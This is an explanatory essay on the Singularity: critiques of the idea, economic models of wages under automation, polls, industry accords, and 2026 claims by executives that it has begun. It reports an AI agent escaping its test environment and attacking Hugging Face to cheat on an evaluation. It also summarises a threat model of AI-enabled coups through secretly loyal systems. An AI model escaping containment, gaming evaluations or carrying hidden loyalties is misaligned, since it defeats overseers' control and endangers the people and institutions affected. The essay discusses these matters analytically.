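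John Gray, a British political philosopher, thinks belief in progress is a remnant of Christianity. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he wrote about Victorian scientists who looked for messages from the dead and Bolsheviks who hoped science would revive Lenin. He grouped Kurzweil with them as someone who looks to science for the escape from death that people used to seek in religion. Kurzweil's actions fit this description. He has taken large numbers of supplements, hoping to live until technology can keep him alive, he helped found a company that sold them, and he has spoken of recreating his dead father with AI.

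The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who helped to develop virtual reality and works at Microsoft, objects more to how the belief affects people living now. In a 2000 essay he called it "cybernetic totalism", the view that people are best understood as computers. He argued that faster chips alone would not bring a Singularity, because software, unlike hardware, did not seem to improve exponentially. Progress in AI software since then has weakened that argument. His other main argument, which has held up better, is that AI systems learn from what millions of people write and draw, and that when a company describes the result as an independent mind, the public forgets those people and the company need not pay them. On this view, companies can benefit commercially from the idea even if the Singularity never comes.

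Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest accusation in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that the far future matters enormously. Gebru and Torres argue that this "bundle" of ideas descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build AGI. They also argue that people who hold these ideas neglect present harms to poor and marginalised people for the sake of an imagined utopia. They say a system meant to do everything cannot be tested properly, because nobody can specify what it should do.

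The claim about influence is well supported, since people from these circles helped fund or found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Transhumanism does descend from eugenics, as Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But that history is weak evidence about someone who came to the subject by worrying about computers. Defenders such as the sociologist James Hughes also object that the acronym joins groups who disagree bitterly. Some want to build superintelligence quickly, and others want governments to forbid it. Thiel, who once funded Yudkowsky's work, has become hostile to it. According to press reports of recordings, he gave lectures in 2025 in which he described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

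In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker argues that the idea appeals so much to the very rich because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies endless growth and therefore profit, and promises to lift every limit, including death. An investor who believes that superintelligence will cure poverty has a moral reason to make the investments he already wanted to make. Becker also disputes the science, arguing, for example, that exponential trends such as Moore's law always end. That argument has to be judged separately from his explanation of the idea's appeal, and Kurzweil usually replies that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off.

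### An idea's origin and its truth

Kurzweil answers the charge that the Singularity is a religious idea by saying that he started from data about computing, not from a wish to be saved. People may doubt this account, but his motives can't settle whether he is right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun in a single dense point. Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it resembled the creation in Genesis. The theory was right despite the resemblance, and most astronomers accepted it after two radio astronomers in the 1960s found the faint radiation left over from that beginning.

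Believers also often reply that a comforting faith would hardly attract so many people who expect the Singularity to kill them. This is a good answer to the charge of wishful thinking, and it fits Yudkowsky and Hofstadter well. It does not answer Geraci, because stories about the end of the world have always included the damned, and a movement that preaches doom can still have prophets, converts and a date for the end.

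If people predict the Singularity because they want to live to see it, their dates should fall just before the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after two people who had noticed it in forecasts by their acquaintances. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the Singularity, so his date fits the pattern only if he lives unusually long, which he takes supplements to try to do.

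In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the pattern on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no sign of it. But over a third of the forecasters had predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, whatever year they were writing in. Experts' forecasts also looked much like those of amateurs and like earlier forecasts that had already failed. The Singularity Institute had assembled the predictions, which gave it an interest in the outcome. However, the result reflects poorly on people who make such forecasts, which is some reason to trust it.

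### What an interest can and cannot tell us

A person's interest in a claim affects how strongly their word supports it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is about to accelerate sharply, and then hears an insider announce that it is. An insider with nothing to gain might say so 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the listener's estimate should rise to 67%. An insider who is selling shares might say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false, so the estimate should rise only to 27%. If the insider would say so whether or not it were true, the estimate should stay at 20%.

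In these examples, the listener's belief never falls below 20% after hearing the claim. Arguments from motive often overlook this. Showing that a company profits from a claim can remove the value of its testimony as evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A critic who dismisses the executives still has to address the measurements. The seller's silence would be more informative than his announcement. With the same figures, the listener's belief should drop to about 6% if the person selling shares did not claim an acceleration.

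Interests are harder to infer than this because one company can have several that conflict. Anthropic has an obvious reason to tell investors that its models are improving quickly, but it also has a reason to tell regulators and its own safety staff that they are not improving fast enough to trigger its policy on dramatic acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, the opposite of what one would expect if the company were simply exaggerating its progress. A reader who had lowered the company's figures to allow for hype would have ended up further from METR's estimate.

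The interest also affects what outsiders can check. Anthropic knows how fast its unreleased models are improving, and it decided which parts of METR's evidence the public could see. METR's conclusion is more credible than the company's own claims because METR was not paid to reach it, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of what Anthropic removed.

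## Who would gain or lose, and who has a say?

Few of the people a Singularity would affect have ever promoted or opposed the idea. Most adults depend on their own or a relative's wages, and economists have worked out in some detail what could happen to wages once machines can do every task people can.

### Workers and owners of capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into a very large number of small tasks. People can do every task, while machines can do a share that grows as computing improves. The tasks are complements, like bus drivers and buses, so output can't rise far unless the economy does more of all of them. In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. Their formula then gives these results, with output and wages both set to 1 when machines can do nothing:

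| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first workers gain nearly everything. Machines are plentiful, so each task they take over lets people put more effort into the tasks that still limit output, and the wage rises almost sevenfold. Once machines do more than about 82% of the tasks, too many people compete for the rest, and the wage falls. At ten-elevenths, or 91%, some people start doing work that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than the equivalent machine costs. The wage has then fallen by about 85% over nine percentage points of automation and is back where it started, although output is eleven times as high. A forecaster who extended the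 trend at 80% would have predicted further large wage gains.

This example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, high returns would attract investment, and more machines would make people scarce again in the tasks only people can do, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over, and output growth settles at 18% a year. In another simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, and wages start to recover after about nine years. Automated research could also raise wages, because better technology makes both people and machines more productive. A shortage of minerals or energy could keep wages low. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they have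 no model that fully combines them.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is more hopeful about the level of wages. He argues that computing power will always have other valuable uses, so employing a person will still make sense if it frees enough of it. The cost of the computing that could replace a worker therefore sets a ceiling on the worker's pay, and he expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI. But computing power keeps growing and the supply of human work does not, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs at most 10^18 calculations a second, while all the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total, which would also be the upper limit on workers'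 share of income.

People in general need not become poorer in either model. The household in Korinek and Suh's model supplies the labour and owns all the capital, so its total income rises elevenfold even though its wage ends up where it began. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that American workers' share of national income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that more automation would still raise average wages while making incomes less equal. That would put today's economy before the peak in the table, but nobody knows how far before.

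A government could try to hold back automation before the peak. In the 20-year simulation, Korinek and Suh find that doing so from about year 14 keeps wages growing exponentially, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Workers would do better if machines did all the work and the owners shared the proceeds. But workers would then have to rely on the owners' goodwill or on the state, because they could no longer threaten to stop working.

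### Scientists

Scientists would probably gain before most other workers, because they could use AI to do more research. According to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank that researchers might each have hundreds or even thousands of specialised AI assistants. He thought AI might create jobs in research.

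Scientists' jobs may not last. Restrepo counts science among the kinds of work that must expand for an economy to keep growing. He expects machines to take over all such work eventually, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Korinek and Suh add that automation destroys the value of the skills it replaces, so the people with the most training lose the most. Under Vinge's definition, scientists would also no longer be able to follow their own field, even if the results were useful and they kept their salaries.

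### States

A country where the leading AI companies are based can tax their profits, and its armed forces may get new systems first. Other countries could lose work to AI without receiving much of the profit. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes in the main version of its model that 45% of automation's gains reach a country's own households through the capital and shares they own, with 15% and 75% as alternatives. The 15% figure is probably closest to the position of a country that rents all its AI from foreign companies.

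Officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings worried that AI would widen the gap between states if some were largely left out. Clark suggested that more countries could take part by building data centres. These would bring in some rent and tax, but most of the profit would still go to the owners of the models running there.

### Small groups who want power

Rulers have always needed other people's work too. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire and officials who will carry out orders, and coups often fail when enough of them refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. The systems they describe would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and could exist without a full intelligence explosion. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials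 and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

They identify three ways this could happen:

- A leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people then adopt, for example in the armed forces.
- A few people keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

The third becomes more likely if one project gets far ahead, as in Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario. If several companies stay within months of one another, as they have so far, a plotter would face rivals with similarly strong systems.

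Davidson and colleagues describe a possible danger but do not establish how likely it is. A plotter would have to trust the AI completely, since nobody else would be left to check it, and might end up handing power to it. They propose some fairly ordinary precautions. AI projects could audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to them more widely, and governments could buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

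### Future generations and AI systems

Future generations have different interests from people alive today. Suppose superintelligence could cure ageing in 2040 with a 5% risk of human extinction, or in 2060 with a 1% risk. Someone who is 80 now might reasonably prefer 2040, because she is unlikely to live until 2060. People born in 2200 would have the cure either way, so the earlier date would bring them almost no benefit and a greater risk of never existing. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if all future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Philosophers dispute whether people who may never exist should count in this way, but anyone who gives them even modest weight has a reason to favour caution.

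AI systems would also be stakeholders if they could suffer or have interests of their own, but nobody knows whether they could. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. The rule would give people a selfish reason to treat weaker machines well if stronger ones might later follow their example.

### Different Singularities, different winners

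The winners also depend on which Singularity arrives.

| What happens | Who would gain | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| People merge with machines (Kurzweil) | People who connect their brains early, and the companies that sell the connection | People who refuse it or cannot afford it |
| The economy grows far faster (Hanson) | Anyone who owns shares, land or machines at the start | People who live on wages and own nothing |
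| Humans lose control of AI | Perhaps the AI systems | Nearly everyone, including shareholders and the leading states |

In Hanson's version, small initial differences in wealth could become very large. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year, while someone with no savings would still have nothing. In Kurzweil's version, the gap might close, because he expects new technologies to stop being expensive once they work well.

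In the wage models, owners' gains depend on courts and governments still enforcing property rights. If humans lost control, shares might be worth as little as jobs. An investor who expects Hanson's Singularity therefore has reason to want it soon, but should want a delay if a loss of control is more likely.

### What the public wants

American polls show little support for the way companies are developing AI now. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, according to a reader's comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, found that 63% wanted rules that would actively prevent superintelligence.

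Both polls had sponsors with a position to defend. It is also easy to agree that people should prove a technology safe first when the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of waiting, such as a later cure for cancer or a Chinese lead. But different wording would have to change a great many answers to turn 5% into a majority.

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed at the launch, including the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. A later newsletter from the institute put the total at almost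 65,000, including some researchers at the leading AI companies.

The statement binds no one, including the researchers who signed it. It also leaves open who would enforce a ban and how to measure scientific agreement or public support. But its second condition, public support, would give ordinary people something close to a veto.

### What AI workers asked for

Employees of AI companies made a more limited request in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing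 the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter's supporters accept the companies' argument that stopping alone would achieve little. Any agreement would need a way to verify that everyone was keeping to it, because each company would do better by continuing while the others waited. The signatories want governments to help build that verification system before it is needed. The request is sensible, but the letter doesn't call on any company to slow down now, so every company, including those whose leaders signed, is free to continue at full speed in the meantime.

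### What companies and governments agreed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the same controls, and a board committee oversees the whole process.

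Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no standard test. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises while checking different things. None of the four promises limits how capable a company's models may become or how fast it may develop them. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

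The accord's title can mislead because, on the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The accord therefore covers the advanced AI that these companies already train and sell, whether or not it is superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called the talks an AI dialogue. Neither government agreed to limit anything. The talks could still matter more than the accord in the long run, because American companies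 often give competition with China as their reason for not slowing down.

### Who was missing

Anyone could sign the 2025 statement, but only employees of AI companies could sign the letter, and only executives and governments took part in the accord and the dialogue. Clark told officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings that call centres were already losing jobs to AI. Call-centre workers in the Philippines had no representative in any of these agreements and cannot vote in the United States or China. American workers can vote in US elections, but no trade union signed the accord. Future generations depend on people alive today to represent them.

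Other governments are not part of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, and the United States opposes a worldwide alternative. At a summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and urged countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A few governments still have influence because of what their companies make. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. A country without such a company can regulate the AI that people use within its borders, but it has little control over research abroad.

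## Has the Singularity begun, as some technology leaders say?

In 2026 at least six technology leaders said that the Singularity had begun or was close. Most said so in a sentence or two on social media or a podcast, without specifying which meaning of the term they intended, so readers have to infer it from the context. Two fuller statements, a letter from the founders of the payments company Stripe and a lecture by Anthropic's Jack Clark, do explain the term.

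### Altman changes his mind about the side

Sam Altman of OpenAI first made the suggestion as a joke, in a six-word story posted on X in January 2025: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about the theory that we live in a simulation, or about how it's impossible to know when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. On the second reading, he was saying that the Singularity would be hard to recognise, without committing to a date.

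By June Altman had made up his mind, and he opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He probably meant a point of no return rather than Vinge's horizon, beyond which prediction is impossible, because he went on to forecast systems that find new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He expected a gradual change in which people get used to each new ability and soon demand it. He wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded that it was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without people.

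By July 2026, Sam Altman had dropped the caveat. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told the *Relentless* podcast (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it, and said he was now thinking about what comes after it. By "the singularity" he seems to mean the period in which companies build superintelligence, and he expects that to be very good for the world.

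### Musk's posts and Hassabis's foothills

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said three times in 2026 that the singularity had begun, each time in reply to someone else's news. In January David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that AI coding tools had let him finish more projects over one holiday than in the previous ten years, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026). Musk answered that "we have entered the singularity". In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent AI advances, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face.

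Musk's third post, on 22 November, made the strongest claim. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Liv Boeree, a commentator, joked that an old question about where a function equals zero now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. Musk replied, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He did not say which model he meant.

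By then Musk had applied the word "Singularity" to a productive holiday, which suggests faster change; a security breach, which suggests loss of control; and a mathematical proof, which suggests superintelligence. He has never said which of these he means.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, writes that Hassabis said this on a Stanford University podcast, though reports differ on where he made the remark. It is the hardest of the declarations to prove wrong, because "foothills" could mean any distance from the singularity itself.

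### Stripe picks a date

Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison has become more definite about the Singularity. In February he saw "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on early 2026 as its first quarter, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*. In April he told an audience that Stripe had declared the previous day to be "day 119 of the singularity", according to the company's transcript, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*.

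In a letter to investors on 19 August, the brothers who founded Stripe and their colleague Will Gaybrick called the Singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", but wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning" of it (full text in Stripe, 2026). The letter announced that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the letter, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine, according to Payments Dive. The three distanced themselves from prophecies about the end of an age. They had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as a jump in the number of new firms, and had chosen to take it seriously.

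That is a mild form of accelerating change. The founders did not announce that AI has surpassed human abilities, though Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* asks what entitles a payments company to announce it. The complaint about thin evidence is fairer, since the letter gives little besides the growth in new firms and Stripe's own results, with revenue up 41% in the first half of the year.

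Stripe later gave Kahn more data. From January, the number of companies incorporating through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up American firms, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage.

These are big changes, but they describe only Stripe's customers. Atlas now handles over a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware, so some of its growth may have come from competitors. The founders admit that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Census data, which cover the whole country, show less dramatic changes. Kahn cites an analysis by the Nasdaq Economic Institute that found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and a fairly flat number of larger new ones. Some people who set up companies alone may be using AI to do the work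 of ten employees, while others may have started a company because they lost their jobs.

Collison's date for the start of the Singularity is also doubtful. In February, he had described a "phase transition" among the businesses that joined in 2025, which would mean the trend changed before that date.

Later in the letter, the founders look forward to a "quadrillion-dollar world", an economy about ten times the size of today's. Growth on that scale doesn't require a Singularity, although the phrase sounds like a forecast of one. By Hanson's figures, a tenfold rise takes about 50 years at the industrial era's usual pace.

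### Clark tells the bankers

Clark gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" on 17 October in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. In *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) describes the Singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He told the economists that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", and then that "the singularity is here".

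Clark based this on AI's recent contributions to science. AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, often supplying the main insight themselves. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, and AI systems could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. Clark stressed that much the same underlying model did most of this work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he expected a feedback loop, in which discoveries lead to improvements in technology and infrastructure that allow people to build better AI.

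Clark's evidence falls short of his definition. He described his examples as "first signs" that AI may be able to do frontier science, and he expected the pace of science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". A few striking results in one year do not establish a rate of scientific progress. He also quoted Vinge on the point where "our models must be discarded", but in the passage he read out, Vinge starts from greater-than-human intelligence, whereas Clark claimed only that AI was now better at software development than the vast majority of software engineers.

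Clark made headlines by saying that by 2030 American output might be as high as $44 trillion, "if AI models diffuse into the economy" over the next year (quoted in Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*). The figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios that his company's economists had published in September. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains the model, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the figures for tasks and unemployment.

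| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| US output, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Gain over an economy without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Unemployment | Little change | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The figure is conditional, not a prediction, and Clark stated only part of the condition in the quoted sentence. According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably need recursively self-improving AI as well as fast adoption. Clark did tell his audience that the number followed from the technology continuing to improve, but a banker who remembered only the quoted sentence might think that fast adoption of existing systems would be enough.

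*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the model, places the extreme case well beyond earlier estimates of AI's effect on productivity. A typical earlier estimate is an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Some economists who read a draft thought it better to treat the extreme case as a thought experiment. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out advanced robots, government policy and financial crises.

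Even in the extreme scenario, the American economy would double about every four and a half years, which is modest by the standards of the Singularity literature. Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires the world economy to double in four years, and in Hanson's new growth mode it would double in weeks or months.

### Has change sped up?

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Altman and Musk in July with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term and that, as far as he knew, only he had asked. He then went through the usual meanings and rejected each.

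Accelerating change is the easiest sense of the Singularity for the executives to defend. To confirm it, we would need to see many technologies improving faster than before, for long enough to rule out a lucky year. AI meets that standard, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mathematics may meet it too. In October OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. Kahn says the papers addressed more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need years to work through them.

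AI's effects are slower to appear in other fields. A drug that AI helped to design still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cited had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Marcus points to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. These reversals are stronger evidence against the companies' boasts than against acceleration, because a technology can improve quickly and still be worse than an employee.

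So some technologies have sped up, and nobody has shown that technology as a whole has.

### Can people still see ahead?

If people had reached Vinge's prediction horizon, they would be losing the ability to follow or forecast events. Alpöge's proof is the closest thing to an example so far.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, rather than an ordinary proof. He had started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One of its techniques does not work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me" and that his own summary of its part of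 the argument "might make zero sense".

Mathematicians confirmed the proof in a day without understanding it. The volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library describe the process in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Using several programs matters because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

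International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was thrilled, though he called AI's role in the proof "slightly unsatisfying". Nobody, he pointed out, has a full understanding of the argument yet. According to the article, the institute offering a million dollars for a solution has not decided whether its rules cover this one.

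Mathematicians have relied on computers for proofs before. In 1976 two of them proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer worked through far more cases than a person could check, but they had devised the argument themselves, whereas Claude supplied some of the ideas.

This lack of understanding is still very limited. A person chose the problem and the approach, everyone knew beforehand what a proof would establish, and people found a way to check the answer. Alpöge intends to understand it and may yet do so. Vinge meant that human models of the world would fail, so a better test would be whether forecasts of elections, wars or prices become much less accurate as AI systems make more of the decisions. None of the executives offered a record of forecast accuracy. The Stripe letter mentions wise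 people whose predictions about AI have already failed, but experts were also wrong about AI in the 1960s.

### Has an intelligence explosion started?

To confirm Good's version, we would need to see a series of AI systems that each design a clearly better successor. The evidence from Anthropic falls short of that, because people still direct the research and METR could not tell whether the acceleration would sustain itself. The process may have advanced since 2025, but nobody has shown that it is past the stage Altman called larval.

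In November, Musk went further and said that superintelligence itself had arrived. Yann LeCun objected the same day that no car could drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that robots still can't match an eight-year-old. Marcus had made a similar point in July by listing ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, existing systems could do at most two. He made that count before the Riemann proof, which might raise the number.

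Both replies are strong against Musk, since one proof covers only one field, but weaker against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. An AI that was excellent at AI research but terrible at driving could still start one, and it might learn to drive well later. LeCun's examples also depend partly on hardware and on how much risk the public will accept from a car.

The measurements so far fit a temporary acceleration and the first months of an intelligence explosion equally well. Altman's first joke, about not knowing which side of the Singularity we are on, describes this uncertainty better than his later statements do.

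### Have people merged with machines?

Kurzweil's Singularity, in which people extend their brains with computers and think a million times better, is the easiest version to rule out. Existing brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer by thought. They carry signals out of the brain and have not improved anyone's thinking on that scale.

Kurzweil sometimes speaks more loosely about merging with machines. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". That view is so broad that it counts anyone who uses a chatbot, or even keeps a diary, as having begun to merge. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the full merger is desirable, because someone who undergoes too many changes may no longer be the same person.

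### Have people lost control?

Some people use "Singularity" to mean the moment when technology escapes human control. If that moment had come, we would expect AI systems to pursue aims that nobody gave them and to keep running when people tried to stop them.

The July attack on Hugging Face met a small part of this. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping was one part of the Singularity, but that the other part, in which AI sets its own goals and sustains itself, "didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

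Marcus added that a person had launched the test, and that either a physical barrier or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. He is right that people could have stopped this machine. But it is still dangerous to rely on someone remembering to switch on the safeguards, and he accepts that current AI is poorly controlled. He also says that people could turn all of it off but don't, mainly because of greed. If every company keeps going because its competitors do, nobody controls the pace of the industry, even though each company can still stop its own machines.

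Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS News in September that there was "a 0 per cent chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). He was answering a former Anthropic employee's warning about extinction, so he contradicted neither Altman nor Clark. A person can believe that the Singularity has started and that everyone will survive it, as Altman apparently does. His figure of zero is hard to justify, because no evidence available in 2026 could rule out every disaster before 2030.

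### How one sentence makes several claims

Whether "We are in the Singularity" is true depends on which of these tests the speaker has in mind. If it means that AI is improving unusually fast and has begun to change a few kinds of work, there is good evidence for it. If it means that superintelligence exists or that people have merged with machines, it is false. The word "in" makes this difference easy to miss, because someone can be "in" a long process whose decisive event may never come.

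The philosopher Nicholas Shackel uses the term "motte-and-bailey" for arguing in a way that lets someone make a bold claim, then retreat to a modest one when challenged. The name comes from a type of medieval castle whose residents lived on open land, the bailey, and retreated to a tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked. For example, a speaker might tell an audience that the Singularity has begun, then tell a sceptic afterwards that he only meant rapid change, while the audience goes on planning for superintelligence.

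The Stripe letter shifts a little between meanings of the Singularity. It defines the term as a bend in some trends, but several pages later it gives "the vicissitudes of the singularity" and a less predictable world as reasons to be glad that Stripe is privately owned. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter for stating woolly ideas with complete certainty. Clark shifts further, from Vinge's greater-than-human minds to a list of good results in science. This needn't be dishonest. Vinge, Kurzweil and Good are all famous for using or inspiring the word, and it is easy to rely on the importance of one meaning while giving evidence for another.

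Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Pointing out that no superintelligence exists does not refute Stripe's founders, who took care not to claim that one does.

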